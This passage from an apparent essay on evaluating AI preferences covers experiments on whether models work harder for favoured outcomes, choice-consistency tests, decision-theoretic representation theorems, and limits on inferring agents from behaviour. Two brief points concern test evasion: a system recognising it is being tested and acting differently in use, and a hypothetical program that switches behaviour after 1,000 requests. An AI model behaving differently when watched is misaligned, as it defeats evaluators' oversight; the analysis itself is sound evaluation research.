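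If the rankings motivated the models, the piece written for the preferred outcome should usually have been better. Across 8,400 pairs, judges chose that piece about half the time. The researchers ran three more comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could notice the difference.

| Difference between the two prompts | Average win rate, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
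|---|---|---|
| Success funds a preferred outcome, not a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An added plea to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on), against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Success funds a harmful cause, against no cause at all | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcomes did so in none. This rules out the explanations that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad or that the models had no room to improve. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that they did not simply ignore the sponsor, though they may have been reacting to harmful text as they were trained to.

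The result is good evidence against treating a fitted ranking as a list of things a model will work for, but it does not show that the ranking is uninformative about the model's choices. A booking agent may prefer that its customers visit Cardiff and still plan a trip to Bangkok just as carefully, and developers presumably want models to behave that way. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

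### Retest in other contexts and versions

People provide a useful comparison because economists can observe the same person's choices in an experiment and in a shop. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They calculated each customer's CCEI from two years of meat and vegetable purchases, and again from 22 experimental choices between two risky accounts. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.946 in the shop and 0.941 in the experiment. But customers who were more consistent in the experiment were not more consistent in the shop, as the correlation between the two scores was indistinguishable from zero. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

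Scores were more closely related within each setting. In a second experiment with 302 people, consistency in choices about risk correlated at 0.41 with consistency in choices about sharing money and at 0.31 with consistency in choices about food. In the supermarket, correlations between scores for different types of food ranged from −0.05 to 0.17, and correlations between scores for different years ranged from 0.11 to 0.19.

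Noisy scores could explain part of this, since random error pushes any correlation towards zero. But if consistency were a single general trait, and random error alone limited the correlations to about 0.15 between years and 0.4 between experimental tasks, we would expect a correlation of about √(0.15 × 0.4), or 0.24, between the shop and the experiment, which would be easy to detect in a sample of 1,055 people. It seems more likely that the two settings call on different abilities, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They found that purchases in the shop were more random and varied with the season, the time of day and discounts, while experimental scores depended on practice, rules of thumb and cognitive ability.

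A company choosing between two purchasing programs should therefore be wary of picking the one that scores higher in a laboratory test. It would do better to repeat the test with the prices, goods and instructions the program will face, including any assigned role.

The results also describe only the version of the system that was tested. Ajayi and colleagues used dated versions of the GPT-5.4 models so that others could test the same ones. When a developer releases an update, the evaluator should run the original questions twice on the old version and once on the new one. If the two old runs agree on 96% of majority picks, and the new version agrees with the old on 95%, there is little sign of change. Agreement of 80% between versions would mean the old scores no longer describe the product.

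Even this leaves gaps, because there are formal limits on how far anyone can predict choices in new situations. A system may also recognise that it is being tested, so two systems that behave the same way on the test inputs may still behave differently in use.

### Explaining a failure

When a system fails one of these checks, it may have no stable preferences, its preferences may depend on the context, or the test may be faulty. The evaluator can often tell which by collecting more data.

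If a system had no stable preferences, its answers would change unpredictably with irrelevant details, and scores fitted to one set of questions would be useless for any other. The language models in these studies did much better than that. Ajayi and colleagues favour a weaker claim, that the models have picked up regularities from their training text without having coherent values. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model might contain several rankings instead of one because its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values. A user who asks once gets an answer from only one of the rankings, so the average over many answers can look stable while individual users get quite different advice.

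Preferences that depend on context change in a regular way. If GPT-4.1's choice of partner depends on the character's gender, the same switch should appear with other names, incomes and descriptions. Adding gender to the description of the options would then make the recorded choices consistent and new ones predictable, as the rule about the most expensive fare did for the booking program. A regular dependence may or may not be acceptable. A travel company would want its program to treat business trips and holidays differently, but probably wouldn't want it to treat customers called Peter and Kate differently.

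The evaluator can check whether the test is at fault by running it on a simulated chooser with stable preferences. Suppose this chooser picks one rung of a ladder over a comparison statement 50% of the time and the next rung 55% of the time. In 20 independent trials of each, the better rung will win fewer times than the worse one about 32% of the time, so a strict test would often fail a chooser whose preferences are stable. The evaluator can also change the format. The jump from 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B shows that forced answers caused much of the apparent mismatch between its stated and revealed rankings.

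More than one explanation can apply to the same system. Some of the dips in the ladder study probably come from steps that changed more than one property. But GPT-5.4 Nano did far better on the same 100 ladders once it could reason, so faulty ladders can't explain all of its earlier failures.

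## Inferring beliefs and utilities from consistent choices

Inferring what the booking program believes and values is harder than testing whether it chooses consistently. Even if the program passes every test when the evaluator changes the wording and the setting, many utility functions will fit a finite record of its choices. Some alternatives would remain even if the evaluator knew every choice the program would ever make.

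### What a finite record leaves open

Choices between lotteries limit a utility to a range. Suppose we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If the program picks Bangkok over a 70% chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), but picks an 80% chance of Cardiff over Bangkok, its utility for Bangkok lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Both 0.72 and 0.78 fit these choices, but the program would take Bangkok over a 75% chance of Cardiff only if the utility were 0.78. The evaluator can offer that choice next, and keep halving the range by testing its midpoint each time.

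The range is wider when the evaluator doesn't know the program's probabilities either. In the earlier test of beliefs and utilities together, a system bought claims that paid $6 if it rained and $1 if it stayed dry, at prices of 60 and 40 cents. We can use the condition μ(s)u′(x) = λp(s) to work out how likely the system must think rain is, but the answer depends on how it values money:

| Utility of $x | Probability of rain that explains the purchase |
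|---|---|
| x (no aversion to risk) | 0.60 |
| √x | 0.79 |
| log x | 0.90 |

A buyer who dislikes risk needs a stronger belief in rain to accept such an uneven payout. Purchases at other prices can distinguish these three buyers. With $2 to spend and both claims costing 50 cents, the square-root buyer would buy 3.72 rain claims and the logarithmic buyer 3.60.

### Rewriting complete preferences

Suppose the evaluator knows all of the program's preferences, and they satisfy Savage's axioms. Savage's theorem then gives a single probability function only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. The result also depends on representing beliefs with numbers that obey the probability axioms and combining those numbers with utilities by the expected utility rule. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that without the expected utility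 rule, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

For example, the program might choose between two bets on a fair die. The first has a utility of 12 if the die lands on six and 0 otherwise. The second has a utility of 5 on an even number and 1 on an odd number. Their expected utilities are 2 and 3, so the program takes the second bet. Here are six ways it could arrive at that choice. The second, fourth and fifth follow constructions in the philosopher Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*.

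| Belief scale | Six | Certainty | Rule for scoring a bet | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 1/6 | 1 | Add up p × u | 2 | 3 |
| 10p | 1.67 | 10 | Add up 10p × u | 20 | 30 |
| Zynda's believability, b = 9p + 1 | 2.5 | 10 | Add up b × u − u | 18 | 27 |
| Multiplicative, m = 10^p | 1.47 | 10 | Multiply the m^u together | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rank-dependent, q = p² | 0.03 | 1 | Weight each improvement by √q | 2 | 3 |
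| State-dependent: 1/2 for six, 1/10 for each other face | 0.5 | 1 | Add up probability × the outcome's utility on that face | 2 | 3 |

The second bet wins every time, and each rule ranks all other bets as expected utility does. The proofs are short:

- **10p:** the score is Σ 10pu = 10 Σ pu, which is ten times the expected utility.
- **Believability:** the score is Σ ((9p + 1)u − u) = 9 Σ pu. Believability is not additive, since five and six score 2.5 each but "five or six" scores 4. The rule subtracts u to compensate.
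- **Multiplicative:** the score is the product of the terms (10^p)^u, which equals 10^(Σ pu) and rises whenever expected utility does.
- **Rank-dependent:** this rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function of the belief in doing at least that well. The weight here is √(p²) = p, and the result is another way of writing expected utility. For the second bet, it is 1 + 1/2 × 4 = 3.
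- **State-dependent:** if the new probabilities are c(s), multiply the utilities in state s by p(s)/c(s). The score is Σ c × (p/c) × u = Σ pu.

The state-dependent version matters most in practice. Suppose one booking program assigns an airport strike a probability of 0.5 and gives an outcome the same utility, x, whether or not there is a strike. A second program assigns a strike a probability of only 0.2, but values the outcome at 2.5x during a strike and 0.625x otherwise. Since 0.2 × 2.5x and 0.8 × 0.625x both equal 0.5x, the two programs make the same choices, even though the second treats a strike as less likely and values the outcome four times as much during one.

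Savage's method of holding the prize fixed and varying the event gives a probability of 0.5 for both programs. Paying for accurate forecasts does not distinguish them either, because the payment is worth four times as much to the second program during a strike. Under a payment rule that would normally reward honest reporting, the second program does best by reporting 0.5, although its actual probability is 0.2. New evidence also fails to distinguish them. If both programs observe something that is four times as likely when there is a strike as when there isn't, the first program's probability of a strike rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the second's from 0.2 to 0.5. After weighting by utility, a strike counts four times as much as no strike for both.

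A program that preferred a train ticket to a plane ticket only during a strike would violate Savage's axioms, because its ranking of outcomes would depend on the state. But multiplying every utility in a state by the same positive number doesn't change how the program ranks outcomes in that state, so checking the axioms can't reveal this kind of state-dependence.

If a fair coin decides whether a simulated strike happens, the evaluator can assume that the program assigns the strike a 50% chance. Under that assumption, if the program's choices give a prize four times as much weight when the strike happens as when it doesn't, the difference must come from its utilities. But the choices cannot confirm the assumption, because a program with constant utilities that assigned the strike an 80% chance would choose in the same way.

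### Are beliefs more than a summary of choices?

Constructivists think that beliefs and utilities only summarise patterns of preference. The philosopher Patrick Maher called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, all six rows of the table describe the same thing, and there is no further fact about whether a program gives a strike a probability of 0.5 or 0.2. This is convenient for someone testing a black box, because there are no hidden beliefs or utilities to discover.

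The main difficulty for constructivism is that beliefs seem to do more than guide choices. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that beliefs are also linked to perception, memory and emotions such as fear. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. The two booking programs might also print different strike forecasts for customers when nothing rewards the programs for accuracy. If they print 50% and 20%, at most one can match how often strikes happen. A constructivist could count printing a forecast as another choice, but then the programs would no longer make all the same choices.

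Meacham and Weisberg argue against using representation theorems as the foundation of decision theory. Philosophers have wanted the theorems to define degrees of belief and utility, and to prove that rational people must have probabilities and maximise expected utility. But a system can choose as if it had utilities without containing any, as the rules program did. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to representing a bank's cash machine as a tireless human teller.

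They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is struck on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem wrongly assigns him his old beliefs and desires.

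To close this gap, we need to claim that the theorem's probabilities and utilities are the chooser's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg think this claim fails both as an empirical claim and as a definition. As an empirical claim about people, it conflicts with evidence that people often violate expected utility theory. If we limit it to people who satisfy the axioms, we have no evidence for it, because we have never met such people. If we make it true by definition, we still need a reason to think the newly defined terms match what we ordinarily mean by belief and desire.

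The same gap affects the argument about rationality. Suppose Jones would maximise expected utility by drinking a fine whisky, but he pours it down the sink. A puritan who maximises expected utility could have the same preferences, so the axioms alone give us no grounds to criticise Jones. The philosopher David Christensen proposed adding a norm that anyone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. Meacham and Weisberg reply that many scales other than probability also satisfy this norm, since it concerns only how beliefs rank by confidence. One of their examples converts a probability p to 1/(1 − p) − 2, which assigns −0.8 to a fair die landing on a given face.

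The Holmes case assumes that someone could have Moriarty's beliefs and desires together with Holmes's preferences. A critic could object that this is impossible if having a belief partly consists in being disposed to act on it. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this objection and reply that such a connection between belief and action needs defending. Their evidence about people is also weaker when applied to a program that has passed the tests. But passing still doesn't show that the program has the inferred beliefs and utilities, because Meacham and Weisberg list several other ways to satisfy the axioms, such as having state-dependent utilities or following a rule other than expected utility.

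The philosopher David Lewis argued that knowing what a system perceives, as well as what it chooses, would not be enough to determine its beliefs and desires. He thought that an agent's beliefs and desires depend on their typical roles in connecting evidence to choices, but that very different sets of beliefs and desires could fit the same evidence and choices. He therefore restricted which sets count as genuinely possible. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, agrees with Lewis and argues that representation theorems do not conflict with his view, because the theorems represent choices in a problematic way.

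The earlier umbrella example assumes that carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry. A system that carries an umbrella whenever it sees clouds might believe this and want to stay dry, or it might believe that umbrellas bring rain and want to get wet. An evaluator who lists staying dry as the outcome of carrying the umbrella has therefore already assumed part of what the system believes.

### Which rewritings change the beliefs?

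Realists hold that beliefs and utilities are real inner causes of choice, so they need to decide which rows of the die table describe different beliefs and which only express the same beliefs in different numbers.

Zynda argued that the theorems can show that rational people have probabilities only if we either treat degrees of belief as unreal or purely qualitative, or use other considerations, such as simplicity, to single out the probabilistic description. Weak realism, the position associated with him, treats as real only what all the descriptions have in common. He took this to be how beliefs rank in strength, so it would be meaningful to say that a system thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that it thinks rain is *much* more likely.

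This loses too much. Meacham and Weisberg observe that we need no thought to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but would need longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence helps explain the difference in time. Zynda's rule also threatens the order itself once we allow state-dependent utilities. The first booking program considers a strike and no strike equally likely, while the second considers no strike four times as likely. (Elliott notes that by "purely ordinal" Zynda may have meant something broader than order.)

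In 2008 the philosopher Alan Hájek gave what he called a "flat-footed" reply to Zynda. He argued that the claim that rational beliefs obey probability theory refers to a particular set of axioms, and believability breaks them, so it is a rival to probability. Elliott objects that beliefs, like lengths, are not numbers. Probabilities and believabilities could both describe the same beliefs, just as 25°C and 77°F describe the same temperature. Hájek's reply works only if at most one set of numbers can correctly describe a system's beliefs, which he does not establish. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise suggests that putting beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1 is a convention.

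Elliott's own view, structural realism, extends the comparison with length. When we lay two rods end to end, we add their lengths in metres to get the total. We could instead write each length L as 10^L and multiply. Hooke's law, for example, which says that the force on a spring is proportional to its stretch, would then need a different formula, but springs would behave as before. Similarly, a new belief scale may need a new rule for combining beliefs with utilities.

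Elliott counts two theories as saying the same thing if we can translate one into the other under these conditions:

- A fixed rule translates each belief number on its own, and another translates each utility number on its own.
- Any beliefs can still go with any utilities.
- The translation preserves every preference.

The scales 10p, 9p + 1 and 10^p pass because a formula can translate the beliefs in each case while the utilities stay the same. A value of 2.5 stored for a die face in a program that uses Zynda's rule would not be a sign of overconfidence. The state-dependent version fails because a fixed rule would have to turn the same utility x into both 2.5x and 0.625x, which no function can do. The two booking programs therefore have different beliefs and different utilities.

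The rank-dependent version includes a third component, the weighting function, which economists usually interpret as an attitude to risk. On that interpretation, a program that squares its probabilities and then undoes the squaring has different beliefs from an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and an attitude to risk that cancels the difference. Elliott allows another interpretation, in which the squared numbers and the weighting function together make up the belief that p describes.

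Structural realism fits how scientists treat other quantities, but we have to judge which translations between theories are sensible before we can say whether the theories are equivalent. To compare the utility of an outcome with its utility in a particular state, we have to decide which numbers correspond to which. Elliott admits that artificial ways of matching them might make more theories equivalent, but dismisses these as formal curiosities. That seems reasonable for the booking programs, though someone with a different idea of which matchings are natural could reach a different answer. Structural realism also assumes that there are real beliefs to describe. Even if we accept it, we would know that the two programs differ but still not know which one we have.

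### Predicting choices in changed settings

The two booking programs agree on every choice that Savage's theorem covers, so an evaluator who picks the wrong description still predicts those choices correctly. But evaluators usually observe a system in some settings and have to predict what it will do in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the limits on such predictions that remain even with unlimited data from the observed setting.

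They assume that the system acts as if it had an internal causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of other variables and hidden factors. The system chooses whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to this model. The evaluator cannot see the model but can observe the utility that results from each decision. They also assume that the system is "grounded" in the observed setting, meaning that for every available decision, its model gives each outcome the same probability that the evaluator observes there.

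Many models can satisfy these assumptions. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a changed setting if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under every model that fits. The system is strongly predictable if the evaluator can rule out every decision but one. The definitions are equivalent when there are only two decisions.

Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call tablets and injections. There are five equally common types of patient, and the evaluator cannot tell which type a patient is. Two types normally have controlled blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that controls everyone's blood pressure. Here is what two possible internal models predict:

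| Patient type | Blood pressure normally controlled? | What works normally (both models) | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Injections | Injections | Injections |
| 2 | No | Injections | Neither | Tablets |
| 3 | No | Tablets | Injections | Tablets |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | Injections | Tablets |
| **Success rate: tablets** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
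| **Success rate: injections** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

In the observed setting, the two models make identical predictions, and a system with either one chooses injections. With the second drug, a system with model 1 still chooses injections, while a system with model 2 switches to tablets. The evaluator cannot determine from the original data which model the system has.

The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because the data already show how those patients respond when their blood pressure is controlled. Their predictions can differ for the other 60% of patients. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of all patients, and injections work for all of them while tablets work for half, so injections start 20 percentage points ahead. In the worst case for injections, tablets would work for all of the remaining 60% and injections for none, which would put injections 40 points behind. In the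 best case, the reverse would hold and injections would be 80 points ahead. Since either treatment could be better, the evaluator can't rule out either one.

The system's choice would be predictable if fewer patients were new to the changed conditions. Suppose 80% of patients already had controlled blood pressure, made up of 60% for whom injections worked and 20% for whom tablets worked. Even if tablets worked for everyone else and injections for nobody else, injections would still work for more patients overall, 60% compared with 40%. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test. The test is exact, in that whenever a decision fails it, some model that fits the data would make the system choose that decision or rank it at least as high as the alternative.

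Observing the system in more settings can narrow the range. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the evaluator cannot rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data. The same holds for certain beliefs about fairness, such as whether the system thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the possible answers always span a range of width 1, so the system's behaviour cannot show whether it considers its decisions fair.

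Some of these assumptions make the evaluator's task easier than it may be in practice. A real system may have slightly wrong beliefs about the observed setting. When Bellot and colleagues allowed a small error of this kind in the medical example, the worst case for injections worsened from 40 points behind to 55. A system might also pursue something related to the measured utility but not identical to it, such as its own idea of a patient's health instead of the intended medical indicator. An evaluator who knows nothing about how the two are related cannot rule out any decision.

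In another respect, the result may be too pessimistic about real systems, because it treats strange models the same as plausible ones. Suppose the medical system assumes that patients whose blood pressure the drug controls respond like patients whose blood pressure was already controlled. Among types 1 and 4, injections always work and tablets work half the time, so the system would choose injections. Many systems might reason this way, but that is a claim about their internal models, and their choices in the original setting would be the same whether or not it were true.

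## Different decision procedures that make the same choices

Even if the evaluator could work out exactly what the booking program values, they would still not know how the program gets from those values to a choice. The scoring program and the rules program agreed on all seven menus of three cities, although only one of them contained scores. Many other pairs of procedures also work differently but make the same choices. Some of these pairs start to choose differently when the evaluator reorders a list, interrupts the program or offers a larger problem, but others agree whatever the evaluator does.

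### Checklists and scores

Suppose a program books flights using a checklist of three properties: safe, cheap and fast, in that order. It first discards every flight that isn't safe, or keeps them all if none is safe. It then does the same for cheap, and then for fast. A second program gives each flight 4 points for being safe, 2 for being cheap and 1 for being fast, and books the flight with the most points.

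| Flight | Safe | Cheap | Fast | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |

The checklist discards flight 2 at the first step. It discards nothing at the second, because neither remaining flight is cheap, and discards flight 1 at the third. Both programs book flight 3.

The two programs agree on every other menu too. When two flights have different properties, the checklist keeps or discards them together until it reaches the first property on the list that only one of them has. If both remain, it then discards the one without that property. That flight also has fewer points, because being safe is worth more points than being cheap and fast together, and being cheap is worth more than being fast. Flights with the same properties tie in both programs.

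Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) prove in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* that choosing by checklist is nearly equivalent to maximising utility. Psychologists and marketing researchers often use checklists to model how people shop, and some of them contrast this with maximising utility. The paper's first theorem is that a system's choices fit a checklist if and only if they maximise a complete and transitive preference relation. We can turn a ranking into a checklist by using properties such as "at least as good as Cardiff" and "at least as good as Bangkok". The checklist may have to be infinitely long if there are infinitely many options.

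A checklist can also be much shorter than the ranking it reproduces. Three yes-or-no properties can separate eight levels of preference, and *k* properties can separate 2^*k*. If we number eight options from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), this checklist always finds the best one available:

1. Is it 5, 6, 7 or 8?
2. Is it 3, 4, 7 or 8?
3. Is it 2, 4, 6 or 8?

A checklist can rank twenty cities with only five properties, and a million levels of preference with only 20. But a property like "ranked 3rd, 4th, 7th or 8th from the bottom" is not something a shopper could notice about a flight. Someone would have to know the ranking first to write such a checklist. Mandler and colleagues make a similar point about a medical rule that withholds an antibiotic from children who have had a fever for less than two days or are under three years old. The natural checklist has three steps. A one-step version is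 possible, but it combines all the conditions into a single property, and a doctor might find it harder to use.

A checklist can reject unsafe flights however fast they are and still trade price off against arrival time, because a single property can include a trade-off, such as "costs under $200, or costs under $300 and arrives before noon". Mandler and colleagues prove that if a checklist always finishes in a finite number of steps, some utility function represents its choices. When amounts can vary continuously, no utility function represents a buyer who always wants more coffee, however small the difference, and considers tea only to break ties. No checklist that always finishes can therefore make that buyer's choices. Conversely, for every utility maximiser that chooses from finite menus, there is a checklist that finishes and makes the same choices.

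Our two programs choose the same flight from any menu described by the three properties, but we can tell them apart by interrupting them. If we stop the checklist after its first step, only flights 1 and 3 are left, and both are safe. If we stop the scoring program when it has scored only flight 2, the best flight it has found is unsafe. The programs also respond differently to small adjustments. If a developer raises the value of "cheap" from 2 points to 3.5, flight 2 beats flight 1 by 4.5 to 4. The checklist has no points to adjust, so a developer who wanted to change its choices would have to reorder or rewrite the properties.

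### Taking the first acceptable option

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means searching until you find something good enough. Suppose a program goes through the cities in alphabetical order and books the first acceptable one, or the last one on the list if none is acceptable. It finds Bangkok and Cardiff acceptable, but not Amsterdam or Dublin.

The program always chooses the option that comes highest in the ranking Bangkok, Cardiff, Dublin, Amsterdam. In general, we can build such a ranking by putting the acceptable options first, in list order, followed by the unacceptable ones in reverse list order. The highest-ranked option on any menu is then the first acceptable one or, if none is acceptable, the last one listed. The program would therefore pass every test for cycles, as long as the list stayed in the same order.

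Reversing the list exposes it:

| Menu | Booked from the alphabetical list | Booked from the reversed list |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, Cardiff | Bangkok | Cardiff |
| Amsterdam, Dublin | Dublin | Amsterdam |
| Amsterdam, Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Bangkok, Dublin | Bangkok | Bangkok |

A program that really preferred Bangkok to Cardiff would book Bangkok both times. Only the comparisons between an acceptable city and an unacceptable one stay the same, so the evaluator should attribute only those to the program. The rest of the ranking came from alphabetical order. *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures* (Oliva and Zahn, 2018) credits Rubinstein and Salant with the more general point that a preference relation can fit the choices perfectly and still have no economic meaning, while the procedure has a clear one.

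If the order of the list changes from menu to menu, the program's choices can form a cycle. Suppose it finds Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff all acceptable, and the evaluator lists Amsterdam before Bangkok, Bangkok before Cardiff, and Cardiff before Amsterdam. The program then books Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in turn, although its standard never changed.

Online shops impose an order of this kind because they show results a page at a time. In Oliva and Zahn's example, a shopper looks for a hard drive among results shown ten to a page. If the shop sorts by price, a shopper who always takes the first result buys the cheapest drive without comparing any prices. If the shop switches to sorting by rating, the same shopper buys the best-rated drive. Oliva and Zahn also show that knowing the procedure can be enough to predict that its choices will be consistent. For example, splitting the list,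 choosing the best option from each part and then choosing between the winners gives consistent choices, provided that irrelevant options don't affect the choice at any stage.

Suppose a maximiser gives every acceptable city a utility of 1 and every other city 0, and breaks ties by taking the first acceptable city, or the last city if none is acceptable. It books the same city as the satisficing program from any list, so reversing the list cannot distinguish them. The evaluator could record which pages each program opens, since a program that scores every option has to open them all. But the maximiser could also stop at the first city with a utility of 1, because no city can score higher, and the two procedures would then hardly differ.

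### Maximising a reward or minimising its opposite

The scoring program gives the cities scores of 1, 4 and 5 and books the highest-scoring city on each menu. A program that scores them −1, −4 and −5 and books the lowest-scoring city makes the same choices, because changing the sign of the scores reverses their order. The evaluator's record is therefore consistent with both a program that always gets what it values most and one that always gets what it values least.

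*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what this means for software that tries to learn what people want by watching them. It describes a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

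Even if an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, every reward function fits that behaviour. For any reward function R, we can choose a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed policy. So whatever a machine designed to help the person does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

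An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then point to three pairs that fit any policy and are very simple by this measure:

| Planner | Reward function | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
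| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | Everything the person does is perfect |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other | Everything the person does is a mistake |

Their argument has four steps:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
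2. We can write each pair in the table as the policy plus a few lines of code. All three are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A realistic pair probably needs more information than the policy contains. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To treat this as a bias, the planner has to specify how much of each price is a mistake. People's judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.
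4. Whatever the length of the realistic pair, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to it.

The first, second and fourth steps are proofs, but they assume a language in which these operations are short, since the length of a description depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann present the third step as a conjecture. It's plausible for people but less so for simple machines. For a chess program, "search ahead for a win" may well be the shortest description of its moves. Simplicity might then favour the right pair over those in the table, though only by a few lines of code. The fourth step would still apply, because "search ahead for a loss, and get it wrong every time" is hardly any longer.

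Other versions of simplicity do no better. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but a combination that uses the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest could still meet the requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about which behaviour is roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

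More observations can't show whether the system maximises R or minimises −R, because the policy already specifies a choice in every situation. The two may be the same theory in different notation. They look that way by the standard Elliott applies to belief scales, because a fixed rule converts one set of numbers into the other and preserves every preference. But the sign matters if anyone reuses the numbers. A company that copied −1, −4 and −5 into a program that maximises would send its customers to Amsterdam, the city the original program books least.

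Two procedures with opposite goals are easier to tell apart when they also reason differently. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice may call because she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he will. If she could see that Bob had the weaker hand, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win. Reading her decision program would also help tell which procedure she is using, provided that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one.

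### Lookup tables

The most extreme way to reproduce a system's choices is to store them. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. To reply, a machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way as the current one and outputs its next line. Its replies would be as sensible as the programmers'. Block argued that the machine would still have no intelligence of its own, because the only intelligence involved was the programmers'.

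We can do the same to the scoring program by running it once on every menu and saving the answers. The copy agrees with the original on all of those menus by construction. But the table grows very quickly:

| What the table covers | Entries |
|---|---|
| Every menu of 3 cities | 7 |
| Every menu of 20 cities | 1,048,575 |
| Every menu of 300 cities | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Up to ten menus in a row from 3 cities, if earlier menus can affect the answer | 329,554,456 |
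| Every string of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10⁹⁴ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The scoring program needs only 300 numbers to cover 300 cities. So an evaluator who knows that a program takes up a gigabyte and handles 300 cities can rule out a complete table. The program may still be using a checklist, a set of scores or something else.

An input that isn't in the table, such as a new city or a conversation longer than the programmers planned for, will expose the lookup table. But for any fixed limit on test length, a large enough table would pass every test. Block accepted that nobody could build his machine, but he thought his argument only required it to be possible in principle.

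### What experiments on finite-state machines can show

A table for whole conversations has to account for memory. In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, the mathematician Edward Moore studied how much we can learn about a black box with memory. A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states. Each time it receives an input, its current state determines its output and its next state. An evaluator who can restart the machine, for example by opening a new conversation, can try many input sequences from the same starting state.

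Moore's work gives a limit on how long these sequences need to be. Suppose one machine has n states and another has m. If any sequence of inputs makes them give different outputs, then some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs does.

To prove this, we first group the n + m states by the output they give to each input. In the second round, we split any group whose members respond differently to some sequence of two inputs, in the third round to some sequence of three, and so on. If a round splits no group, later rounds won't either, because what happens after the first input depends only on which groups the next states belong to. If the first round leaves only one group, no states differ at all. Otherwise it leaves at least two, and each later round adds at least one until the splitting stops. There can be at most n + m groups, so no group splits after round n + m − 1.

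Suppose a program books the highest-scoring city for the first 1,000 requests in a conversation and the lowest-scoring one from then on. It needs 1,001 states to keep count, while the ordinary scoring program needs only one. By Moore's limit, 1,001 requests must be enough to tell the two programs apart. Fewer would not be enough, because both programs make the same choices for the first 1,000.

The evaluator can use the limit only after bounding the number of states. Moore also proved that for any experiment on a machine, a different machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment would distinguish them. If the evaluator had stopped after 1,000 requests, the program that switches would have looked normal. A language model with a limited context window and a temperature of zero can be described as a finite-state machine, but the number of states may be as large as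 the number of texts that fit in the window, so the limit is far too high to use.

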